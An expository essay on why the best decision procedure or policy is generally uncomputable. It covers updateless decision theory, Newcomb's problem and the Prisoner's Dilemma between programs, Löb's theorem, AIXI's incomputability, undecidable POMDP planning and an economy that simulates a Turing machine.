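# Why the best decision procedure cannot in general be computed, and when agents that reason about programs can still choose well

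## The problem of choosing a decision procedure, and the logic it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on things outside its control. Decision theorists usually ask which of the available acts is best, given what the agent believes and wants. In a newer branch of the subject, on the border of game theory, mathematical logic and computer science, they ask the same question about *decision procedures*, which are programs that take a description of a situation and return an action. When the world and the other agents in it are also programs, one can try to prove which decision procedure does best across all the worlds in which it might have to run.

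Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described an agent with its own source code S and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The agent has to produce an output string Y. "Run S" is no answer to the question of how it should do so, Dai remarks, because the thing to settle is what S ought to be in the first place. Suppose that the world is one of the programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, and that each of them calls S wherever the agent acts. Write uᵢ(S) for the utility that results when Pᵢ runs with S in place. The best source code is then the S that maximises

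V(S) = p₁·u₁(S) + p₂·u₂(S) + p₃·u₃(S) + …

Dai's version is more general. It assigns a utility to each list of execution histories, with one history per world. The weighted sum is the special case in which the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another.

No algorithm can carry out this maximisation in every case. There may not be a maximum, since there are infinitely many programs and their expected utilities could approach a limit that none of them reaches (for example, if a program that prints the number n has utility 1 − 1/n). The natural target is then an *epsilon-optimal* program, one whose expected utility is within a stated margin epsilon of the supremum over all programs.

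### A standard, and a procedure that meets it

The standard for judging which choice is best is different from the procedure for finding that choice. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A trip's length doesn't depend on the method used to find it, so one can grade a quick method by how much longer its trips are than the shortest. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a 2010 post about agents that are programs, had hoped for a similar standard in decision theory. The obstacle the commenter saw was that, in that setting, "what would happen if I did X" seemed to depend on the algorithm making the decision.

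In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) seek a process that takes a description of an environment and of an agent inside it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. They acknowledge that nobody could run this process, but it would serve as the standard that practical methods approximate. They doubt that anyone who cannot define the best decision in theory is ready to design heuristics for finding it.

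The difficulty with counterfactuals is easiest to see when everything is deterministic. A deterministic program in a deterministic world takes exactly one action, so it is unclear what utility "would have" followed from the others. Evidential decision theory computes expected utility conditional on the agent's taking the action, but an accurate enough description of the agent gives probability zero to every action except one, and probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by cutting the links from its causes in a causal graph, setting the action by hand and working out the effects. This holds fixed whatever the action does not cause, including the behaviour of an exact copy of the agent, even though the copy must act as the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals does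 not yet exist.

### Actions, policies and programs

A puzzle called Counterfactual Mugging shows the problem with a standard that ranks single actions. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 when asked. *Counterfactual Mugging* calculates that, before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth −100 × 0.5 + 10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950. After the coin has landed on the losing side, paying only loses the agent $100.

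Dai turned the puzzle into a short program. The agent starts with a balance of 100. On heads, the program calls S("heads") and subtracts 100 if the output is "give $100". On tails, it runs Omega's prediction of S("heads") and adds 10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". If the prediction is accurate, code that pays ends with 0 or 10,100, averaging 5,050, while code that refuses ends with 100 either way.

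A *policy* is a complete table that assigns an action to every possible observation, and *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which grew out of Dai's post, is the view that an agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, before any observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote down two versions exactly. In the earlier one, UDT1, the agent receives an input X and returns the output Y that maximises

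Σ M(X, Y, E)·U(E),

where the sum runs over all lists E of execution histories, U(E) is the utility of a list, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the worlds would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on X. In the later version, UDT1.1, the agent first finds the whole input-output table f that maximises

Σ M(f, E)·U(E),

and then returns f(X). The change matters when outputs on different inputs have to fit together. Suppose that a world calls the agent once with input 1 and once with input 2, and pays $10 only if the outputs differ. An agent that weighs its outputs separately for each input may find "left" and "right" equally good both times, break both ties the same way and earn nothing. Weighing whole tables removes the problem. Both versions leave the function M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", unspecified, so the formulas give a standard and leave the procedure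 to be supplied.

Choosing a program involves more than choosing a table, because many programs share one table but differ in length, running time and text, and the payoff can depend on any of these. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, so that an action has a lower payoff if choosing it takes more computation. A decision problem is *extensional*, or *fair*, if the payoff depends on the action taken and not on the code that produced it. A fair problem with finitely many observations and actions has only finitely many tables, so one of them is best, and a program that looks up its entries is a best program. This argument shows that a best program exists, but not how to find it.

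### Newcomb's problem as a program

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which credits its basic idea jointly to Vladimir Nesov, writes this problem as two programs. The *universe program* U() computes the utility obtained, and the *agent program* A() outputs 1 to take only the second box or 2 to take both. A() has the source code of U() and of itself.

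```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The call to A() in the line for box2 is the prediction, and the call in the last line is the choice. If A() returns 1, U() returns 1,000,000, and if A() returns 2, U() returns 1,000. U() could return 0 or 1,001,000 only if the two calls returned different values, which is impossible because A() is deterministic. The classic argument for taking both boxes is that doing so adds $1,000 whatever the second box holds, and this argument relies on comparisons with those two impossible amounts.

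Wolfgang Schwarz disputes that the better-paid program is the more rational one. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he considers a version of the problem with transparent boxes and holds that it is rational to take both, since that guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. His objection concerns what an agent should do at the moment of choice, whereas the maximisation over programs concerns which text a programmer should write before any predictor reads it. There is less to dispute about the programmer's question, because Soares and Fallenstein observe that causal decision theory itself recommends building agents that will do well in problems of this kind, as long as the problem has not yet begun.

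A crude method would be enough for this particular U(). The agent could replace every call to A() with 1 and run the result, do the same with 2, and choose whichever number gives the better result. But the predictor might run a differently written program that always gives the same output as A(), and the agent would then have to work out that the two are equivalent. Dai calls effects of this sort the logical consequences of a choice. The agent also can't just run U() to see what happens, because U() calls A(), which would run U() again, and so on forever. *From halting oracles to modal logic* points out that the universe program can just run the agent, while the agent has to use abstract reasoning, such as proofs, about the universe.

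The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* searches all formal proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "A() = a implies U() = u", picks the theorem with the largest u, and performs the corresponding a. In Newcomb's problem, both theorems it needs follow from the text of U() alone, and it takes one box. Such a search may not be reliable in general, because if A() does not equal a, the implication is true for every value of u.

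### How a program can contain its own text

An agent that proves things about itself needs its own source code, and it may look impossible for a program to hold a full copy of itself with room left over to do something with the copy. The solution is to store a template with a gap, and to fill the gap with a quotation of the template. In Python two lines are enough:

```
t = 't = {!r}\nprint(t.format(t))'
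print(t.format(t))
```

The program prints exactly its own text. Such a program is called a *quine*, and it could analyse its text instead of printing it.

Kleene's recursion theorem is the general result that, for any computable function F(e, x), there is a program e that returns F(e, x) on every input x. So a programmer can write "my own source code" anywhere in the description of a program, and some real program will fit that description. The proof uses the template trick again. For any program q with two inputs, let d(q) be the text of the program "on input x, run q on the pair (q, x)". Let q be the program that computes F(d(y), x) from a pair (y, x), and let e be d(q). On input x, e runs q on (q, x), which returns F(d(q), x). This is F(e, x), because e is d(q).

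### How hard a question can be

Some of the results below show that a problem has no general solution method, and others show that every method takes too long. They use the following standard terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | One algorithm answers every question in the class correctly | Is a given number prime? |
| Undecidable | No single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly | Does a given program ever halt? |
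| Limit computable | An algorithm's successive guesses eventually settle on the right value, without any signal that they have | Does a given program ever halt? Guess "no", run it, and switch to "yes" if it stops |
| P | Decidable in time that grows at most as a polynomial in the length of the question | Does a road map contain a route from one town to another? |
| NP | A "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Is there a round trip through these cities shorter than 1,000 km? |
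| PSPACE | Decidable with an amount of memory that grows at most as a polynomial | Is "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true" correct, and likewise for longer formulas of this type? |

The halting problem appears twice because a question can be undecidable and still limit computable. The guess changes at most once, from "no" to "yes", but while it is "no", nobody can tell from the guesses alone whether it will change. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that many complexity theorists believe P is smaller than PSPACE, but this remains an open problem. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and no other problem in the class is harder. It is *intractable* if an algorithm can solve it in principle, but the time required is believed or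 proved to grow too fast with the size of the problem.

### Peano Arithmetic and Löb's theorem

*Peano Arithmetic* (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms mention only numbers, but any text can be coded as a number, so PA can also express statements about programs. For example, "A() = 1" becomes the statement that some number codes a finished run of A with output 1. If a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does, with a proof that follows the run step by step. But for some programs that never halt, PA cannot prove that they never halt.

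Proofs are finite texts too, and a machine can check them. There is therefore an arithmetical sentence, written □φ and read "box φ", that expresses that φ has a proof in PA. PA is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. PA is in fact sound, so for every sentence φ the implication □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") is true. One might expect PA to prove all these implications. Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that it proves hardly any of interest:

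**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The proof needs three facts about the box, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as Löb's conditions:

- (a) If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- (b) PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (c) PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Condition (a) holds because PA can check a given proof. By (b), if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. Condition (c) is (a) carried out inside PA. The remaining ingredient is Gödel's *diagonal lemma*, the arithmetical counterpart of quining, which lets a sentence refer to its own code number. It gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ ("if ψ is provable, then φ").

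Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by (a).
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 3 by (b) again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by (c).
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. ψ, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □ψ, from line 8 by (a).
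10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7. The earlier lines show within PA that if ψ is provable, then φ is provable, and the assumption is needed to get from "φ is provable" to φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be a contradiction, ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. Since PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, and an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove there that its proofs never reach false conclusions.

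Löb's theorem can also be used to show that certain sentences are provable. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own *un*provability, is true but has no proof in PA. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about sentences equivalent to their own provability, and Löb's theorem shows that these are provable. If PA proves that φ is equivalent to □φ, then it proves □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ. Programs that act on proofs about each other can end up in the same kind of circle.

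### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The standard test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and receive these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns 2p + 1, so defecting is better for every p. Against an exact copy of oneself, p is not fixed, because the universe program calls A() twice and the two outputs agree. The only possible payoffs are therefore 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

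*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the attempts to extend this reasoning beyond copies. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. Howard compared such players to two good students who must arrive at the same answer to the same sum. But similarity is vague, and in the 1980s Ken Binmore made the setting precise by treating the players as Turing machines that exchange their code numbers before play, though he went on to reject cooperation as irrational. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each found a program for this setting, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It obtains its own source code by quining, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical, and defects otherwise.

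Moshe Tennenholtz, in 2004, placed this program in a larger game, in which the move of each player is to submit a program. Let u₁(p, q) and u₂(p, q) be the payoffs to the two owners when program p meets program q and each receives the other's text. (The rules must also fix what happens if a program never answers; suppose that this counts as defection.) The pair (p, q) is a *program equilibrium* if

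u₁(p, q) ≥ u₁(p′, q) for every program p′, and u₂(p, q) ≥ u₂(p, q′) for every program q′.

Two programs are in equilibrium if neither owner could gain by replacing their own program while the other's stays in place. Two CliqueBots meet this condition because each earns 2, while an owner who submitted any other text would face defection and earn at most 1. Cooperation in a single round is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium, without assuming that the players think alike. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, earning 1 each, so the definition does not guarantee the better outcome. The original maximisation problem also changes when the worlds contain other people's programs, because the best source code then depends on what the others submit, and they face the same choice.

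CliqueBot also responds to differences in its opponent's text that do not affect behaviour. Two CliqueBots that differ only in a variable name defect against each other, so each owner gets 1 less than if both had cooperated. A program can avoid this problem by running its opponent to see what it does, but two such programs would run each other forever. FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, avoids both problems, and Löb's theorem implies that it cooperates with itself.

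## Why no algorithm can find the best program in general

An algorithm that finds the best program would have to work for every set of worlds and every set of opponents. One obstacle is that a world may run for any length of time before it produces a reward. Another is that there are infinitely many programs to choose from, which is an obstacle even when every run is short. The proofs for both start from the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

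The halting problem is undecidable. Suppose that an algorithm H returned "yes" for every program that halts and "no" for every program that doesn't. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own text, so there is a program e that runs H on itself, then loops forever if H returns "yes" and halts if H returns "no". H therefore gives the wrong answer for e, which contradicts the assumption about H.

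To show that another problem is undecidable, one can give a *reduction*, a mechanical way of turning any program M into an instance of that problem whose answer reveals whether M halts. An algorithm for that problem would also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

### A world that may never finish

For any program M, consider this universe program, and let a run that never finishes count as utility 0.

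```
def U():
    if A() == 0:
        return 1
    run(M)
    return 2
```

Suppose the world program U() gives utility 1 for action 0, and for action 1 gives utility 2 if the program M halts and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that took the text of any such U() and returned the best action would return action 1 exactly when M halts, so it would solve the halting problem. This is true even though the world contains no predictor or copy of the agent, and there are only two actions to compare.

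Accepting an action that is only close to the best does not make the problem computable. If M halts, action 0 falls short of the best payoff by 1, and if M never halts, action 1 does. Any method that guarantees a loss below 1 must therefore return the best action every time. An agent that tosses a fair coin has an expected loss of 1/2 in either case, and no algorithm can guarantee a lower expected loss. To do so, it would have to take action 1 with probability above 1/2 if M halts and below 1/2 if M never halts. We could then find out whether M halts by adding up the probabilities of the coin sequences that lead to each action until one of the totals passed 1/2.

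The best action is still limit computable, as the halting problem is, but this is of limited use to an agent that must act by a deadline.

### An opponent that looks for a certain text

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, suppose the opponent is a program Q that searches the other player's text for a complete record of a run of M, from its first step to its halt. Q cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Q can check a record mechanically, because each line must follow from the previous one by the rules of M, so Q halts against every opponent.

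If M halts, the record exists, and a player can get a payoff of 3 by pasting it as a comment into a program that defects. If M never halts, no text contains such a record, so Q defects against everyone and the best possible payoff is 1. Deciding whether any program can get Q to cooperate is therefore equivalent to the halting problem. Nor can an algorithm always return a program whose payoff is less than 2 below the best. If it could, we could decide whether M halts by running Q on the returned program, because Q would cooperate exactly when M halts.

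Nothing in this game runs for long, and one can find the payoff of any program that halts by playing it against Q. But the texts can be of any length, and no computable function of the length of M bounds the length of the record. If such a function existed, one could run M up to the bound and conclude that it never halts if it hadn't stopped by then. If the rules allow only programs of up to n symbols, an algorithm can try them all.

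The opponent makes the problem unfair (not extensional) by rewarding a text instead of an action, but the same difficulty arises in fair problems. In one fair problem, the action itself is a text of any length, and the payoff is 3 if the text records a halting run of M and 1 if it doesn't. The problem with two actions above is also fair. It has only two possible tables, but an algorithm can't compare their payoffs.

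### Rice's theorem

Instead of searching for a program, one could start with a given program and ask what it does. In the 1950s Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program has it. A program's behaviour here means which output it gives on each input and on which inputs it never answers.

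The proof is another reduction. Suppose that a program that never answers on any input lacks the property (if it has the property, the same argument works with the opposite property), and let g be a program that has it. Given M, we can write the program "on input x, first run M, then run g on x". If M halts, the new program behaves just like g, so it has the property. If M never halts, the new program never answers, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

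"Does this program take only one box?" and "Does this program cooperate with CliqueBot?" are both questions of this type. An agent therefore has no test that works for all opponents, so it must either restrict the opponents it deals with or leave some unclassified. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 symbols, or about a limited part of its run, such as whether it halts within 1,000 steps. It also doesn't prevent anyone from working out what a particular program does. For example, a program whose only line is "return C" cooperates.

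### When a margin of error helps

Suppose instead that action 0 has payoff 0, and action 1 has payoff 2⁻ᵗ if M halts at step t and 0 if M never halts. Action 1 is better than action 0 exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether it is better. But an algorithm can always make an epsilon-optimal choice. It runs M for N steps, where 2⁻ᴺ is smaller than epsilon. If M has halted by then, it takes action 1. If M hasn't, the payoff of action 1 is below epsilon, so either action will do. For an epsilon of 0.001, ten steps are enough.

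An agent could avoid the comparison by always taking action 1, which is never worse, but a slightly different world rules this out. Let action 0 have payoff 2⁻ᵗ if M halts at step t with output 0, let action 1 have payoff 2⁻ᵗ if M halts at step t with output 1, and let all other payoffs be zero. Suppose an algorithm B always returned a best action, with any choice allowed in a tie. Let M be the program that obtains its own text, runs B on the world built from M, and outputs the action that B did *not* return. M halts because B always returns an action, so the other action has a positive payoff while B's has none, and B's action is not the best. So no algorithm can find a best action in all these worlds, though running M for N steps again gives an epsilon-optimal one.

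Whether the agent can safely stop watching a run depends on how the payoff changes with the delay. With payoffs of 2⁻ᵗ, a run that halts late is worth little, so the agent can eventually stop. In the world with a payoff of 2, a halt after a billion steps is worth as much as a halt after three, so waiting longer never makes it safe to stop.

### One case and a method for all cases

For any single program M, one of the two actions is best, and one of the two programs "return 0" and "return 1" outputs it, so a very short program solves each problem. The same reasoning applies to any single problem with finitely many actions. This doesn't contradict the undecidability results, which concern one method that has to give the right answer for every M.

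In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps m. Only finitely many policies differ within the first m steps, so one can write down the best of them in finitely many bits, which makes it trivially computable. They therefore ask whether the function that takes m and returns the best policy for that lifetime is computable.

Knowing that one of two constant programs is right also doesn't help much without knowing which one. Some programs never halt even though PA can't prove it. If M is one of them, action 0 is best and "return 0" chooses it, but nobody who reasons only in PA can prove this.

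A single problem can cover all the cases. Suppose the programs are numbered M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and the agent sees a number n drawn with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The agent then chooses between a certain payoff of 1 and a payoff that is 2 if Mₙ halts and 0 if it doesn't. This is one fixed expected-utility problem, and one table of actions is best for it. No program can compute that table, because it lists the answers to the halting problem, and any program that departs from it has a lower expected payoff.

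Epsilon-optimal programs still exist for this world. A program that stores the correct answers for the first N numbers and takes the certain payoff otherwise loses at most 2⁻ᴺ. But no algorithm can produce an epsilon-optimal program for any given epsilon. A wrong answer for number n loses at least 2⁻ⁿ, so a program with a smaller total loss must give the correct answer for Mₙ. Such an algorithm could therefore be used to decide whether any given Mₙ halts.

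### The universal agent AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an attempt to define an ideal agent for an unknown world. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, call it the "gold-standard" for decisions in such worlds. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts with a positive weight w(ν) for every environment ν in a very large class, and combines their predictions in the mixture

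ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ w(ν)·ν(observations and rewards | actions).

It then takes the action with the highest expected total discounted reward according to ξ, assuming its later actions will be optimal too. The class includes every computable environment and some that may stop producing observations, much as the world above never finishes if the agent takes action 1 and M doesn't halt. AIXI resembles Dai's weighted sum over worlds with a particular choice of worlds and weights, except that AIXI's environments respond only to the agent's actions and don't contain the agent's program.

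Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be at least limit computable, because nothing beyond that can guide practical research. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets the same requirement and describes limit computable functions as those with an *anytime algorithm*, which gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. Leike and Hutter use the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which sorts questions by their logical form, to measure how far AIXI is from meeting this requirement.

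| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | Is there a k such that S(n, k)? | Does program n halt? |
| Π₁ | Does S(n, k) hold for every k? | Does program n run forever? |
| Π₂ | Is there, for every j, a k such that S(n, j, k)? | Does program n halt on every input? |

Each further switch between "for every" and "there is" raises the level by one. A question is Δₘ if it is both Σₘ and Πₘ. The Δ₁ questions are the decidable ones, and the Δ₂ questions are the limit computable ones.

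The weights in AIXI depend on a universal machine, which is roughly the programming language used to write the environments. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is incomputable for every choice of this machine. If AIXI were computable, there would be a computable environment that runs AIXI's program, gives reward 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives reward 1 at every step after the agent first does something else. This environment has some positive weight w in the mixture. If AIXI acts in it, AIXI learns to predict the rewards that follow from its own behaviour, and its estimate of its future reward falls towards 0. But deviating has an expected value of at least w under the mixture. Once the estimate falls below w, AIXI isn't maximising expected reward, which contradicts its definition.

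They locate AIXI more exactly for an infinite future with discounted rewards.

| Agent | Best policy | Epsilon-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting rewards only in histories that go on forever | At most Δ₄; not limit computable for some universal machines | At most Δ₃; not limit computable for some universal machines |
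| AIXI, counting all rewards | At most Δ₃; not computable | Limit computable; not computable for some universal machines |

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is not limit computable under its usual definition, which counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. One of their two reasons is that actions can tie. Increasingly accurate approximations of two actions' values eventually show which is larger if they differ, but never show that they are equal. An agent that accepts an epsilon-optimal action doesn't need to know whether the actions tie, and this lowers the problem's level in the arithmetical hierarchy by one.

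The other reason is the condition that the history goes on forever. This condition also has strange effects unrelated to computability. Suppose that one action pays 1 and the environment then ends, while the other pays 0.01 and the environment continues without further rewards. An agent that counts rewards only in unending histories takes the 0.01. An agent that counts every reward it receives sensibly takes the 1, and it also has an epsilon-optimal policy that is limit computable. Epsilon can even shrink towards 0 over time at any computable rate.

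Even this improved version can face the halting problem when the values of its actions differ by a fixed amount. For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that signals a number n and then offers two actions. One pays 1/2 at every later step. The other pays 1 at every later step if the nth instance of a halting-type problem has the answer "yes", and otherwise the environment ends at some point without paying. They choose a universal machine that gives this environment enough weight for the values of the two actions to always differ by at least 1/8. Any policy that stays within 1/9 of the best value must then answer every instance correctly. This is consistent with the proof that the improved version is limit computable, since the halting problem is limit computable too.

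Replacing AIXI's exhaustive search through future actions would not by itself make the agent computable. Catt and colleagues define an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching for the best one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, its expected performance approaches AIXI's. But Self-AIXI uses the same kind of mixture over environments, and Catt and colleagues attribute AIXI's incomputability to that mixture, since it has to include all computable environments.

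### Planning with incomplete information

AIXI has to consider infinitely many worlds, but even an agent with a complete description of a single finite world may be unable to compute a good plan if it can't see everything that happens there. The standard model of this situation is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It has finitely many states, actions and signals. At each step the agent acts, the state changes at random with known probabilities, and the agent earns a reward. It then receives a signal that may reveal only part of the new state.

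Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether there is a plan that succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They adapted a known result about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one. The result is that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine accepts any string with a probability above a threshold. If the symbols stand for actions, a string is a plan that the agent carries out without observing anything. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that planning is undecidable even for such an agent. There are finitely many states, but the agent has to act on a probability distribution over them, and this distribution can take infinitely many values as the plan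 gets longer.

Madani and colleagues extended the result to infinite-horizon POMDPs with four goals: high discounted total reward, high undiscounted total reward, high average reward, and avoiding certain states. They say the results also cover the corresponding approximation problems, and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* likewise describes near-optimal planning with discounted rewards as undecidable. For discounted rewards, this can't be right if "approximation" means coming within a fixed margin of the best expected value. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) and *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) both state that an algorithm can approximate the discounted value.

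Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The rewards after the first T steps then add at most 0.9ᵀ/(1 − 0.9) to the total, which is below 0.01 for T = 66. An agent can therefore ignore all later steps, compare the finitely many plans for the first 66, and lose less than 0.01. Whether the best value *exceeds* a given threshold is still undecidable. If it does, a close enough approximation will eventually show this, but if the value equals the threshold, no approximation can rule out that it is slightly higher.

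For expected reward, the results fit together as follows.

| What the agent maximises | Is it decidable whether the best value exceeds a threshold? | Can an algorithm approximate the best value? |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted reward, infinite horizon | No | Yes |
| Undiscounted total reward, infinite horizon | No | No |
| Long-run average reward | No | No |
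| Probability of ever reaching a target | No | No |

The last three rows have no discounting, so a success counts in full however late it comes, just like the payoff of 2 for a program that halts. Limiting the total reward doesn't change this. If the agent earns 1 when it reaches a target and nothing afterwards, its total reward can't exceed 1, but its expected total reward is the probability of reaching the target. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, cite a 2003 result that no algorithm can approximate this probability to within any non-trivial constant. (A guess of 1/2 is always within 1/2 of the truth.)

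A strategy has *finite memory* if a machine with finitely many memory states can carry it out. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, for long-run average reward, every POMDP has an epsilon-optimal strategy with finite memory for every epsilon. An algorithm can list all such strategies and compute what each one earns, so it will eventually reach an epsilon-optimal one. But it can't in general tell when it has, because a strategy with more memory might do much better. Like the player who faces Q, it is searching for a finite text of unknown length. The approximation problem is exactly as hard as the halting problem.

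For some other goals, finite memory isn't enough. Chatterjee and colleagues mention problems in which success depends on which states recur infinitely often. In some of these, a strategy with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1, but every strategy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0.

Some special cases are easier than the general problem. Fijalkow and colleagues show that an algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching a target in any POMDP where the current state, the action and the signal together determine the next state. An agent that once knew the state of such a POMDP could keep track of it from then on. One example is a version of the "Tiger" problem, in which an agent listens at two doors to find out which has a tiger behind it. The agent may never be certain where the tiger is, but the tiger doesn't switch doors unnoticed while the agent listens.

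Taking risk into account doesn't remove the undecidability either. Latha and colleagues consider agents that care about the variance of their rewards or about their worst outcomes, as well as the average. The threshold questions for undiscounted total reward and long-run average reward remain undecidable for every risk measure they examine. For discounted rewards, it is still unknown whether the question is decidable for two of the measures.

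### A planner in a finite economy

Chandra and Chandra (1993), in *Undecidability in Macroeconomics*, obtained a similar result for a social planner who knows how every member of a finite economy behaves. Their example is a government that wants to know whether a proposed subsidy for farmers will benefit the poor. The abstract question is whether an impulse given to one member of the economy, such as an additional endowment of goods, will ever affect a certain other member. No algorithm can answer this for every economy and every impulse.

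The proof uses an economy that imitates a given Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The economy has one trader for each internal state of the machine, and the amounts of goods that pass between the traders encode the tape. One number encodes the cell under the machine's reading head and the cells to its left, and another encodes the cells to its right. Each number is a base-3 fraction with one digit per cell, starting with the cell nearest the head. For example, the digits 1, 0, 1 become 1/3 + 0/9 + 1/27 = 10/27.

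Each trader receives two amounts, a and b, maximises a utility function with diminishing returns, and trades with one of two neighbours. The utility functions make the amounts passed on represent the next state of the tape. In Chandra and Chandra's worked example, the trader buys the amounts 3a − 1 and (1 + b)/3. If a is 10/27 and b is 1/3, the new amounts are 1/9 and 4/9. In base 3, the digits 1, 0, 1 and 1 have become 0, 1 and 1, 1. The 1 that was under the reading head now belongs to the cells on its right, as if the head had moved one step left. The impulse reaches the trader who represents the halting state if and only if the machine halts.

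Chandra and Chandra also prove the result for one particular economy, which imitates a universal machine and in which only the initial impulse varies. Even knowing everything about that economy therefore does not provide a method that works for every impulse. Predicting whether an impulse reaches a chosen trader becomes a problem of choice if the planner pays 1 to release the impulse and gains 2 if it arrives. The payoffs from releasing it and not releasing it then differ by 1 whether or not it arrives, so allowing a small margin of error does not help.

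They take this as a challenge to the theory of rational expectations, which assumes that people can work out whatever follows from the information they have. How much this matters for real economies depends on whether they resemble the construction. They acknowledge that questions about finite time horizons and some questions about economies with identical agents are decidable. The construction also requires amounts of goods to have unlimited precision, because a single number has to encode a tape of any length. If the traders round every amount to a fixed number of decimal places, the impulse can be in only finitely many states. One can then follow it until it either reaches the chosen trader or returns to an earlier state and so will cycle forever. This settles the question in every case, though with many traders and many decimal places the number of states may be enormous.

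## Why the search stays infeasible when everything is finite

Suppose an agent makes ten observations, each with a yes-or-no result, and then chooses between two actions. It can face 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs. A policy picks one of the two actions for every input, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and each additional observation squares that number. If every run of the world is short, the best policy is computable, because an algorithm can try each policy in turn and keep the best. But a computer that had tried 10¹⁸ policies per second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

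The best candidate can be easy to find even when there are a large number of candidates. If the payoffs for each input don't depend on what the agent does on other inputs, the agent can choose for each input separately, and 1,024 comparisons are enough to fill in the whole table. A navigation program likewise finds the shortest route between two towns without listing all the routes. Showing that a problem is hard requires ruling out all shortcuts of this kind, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

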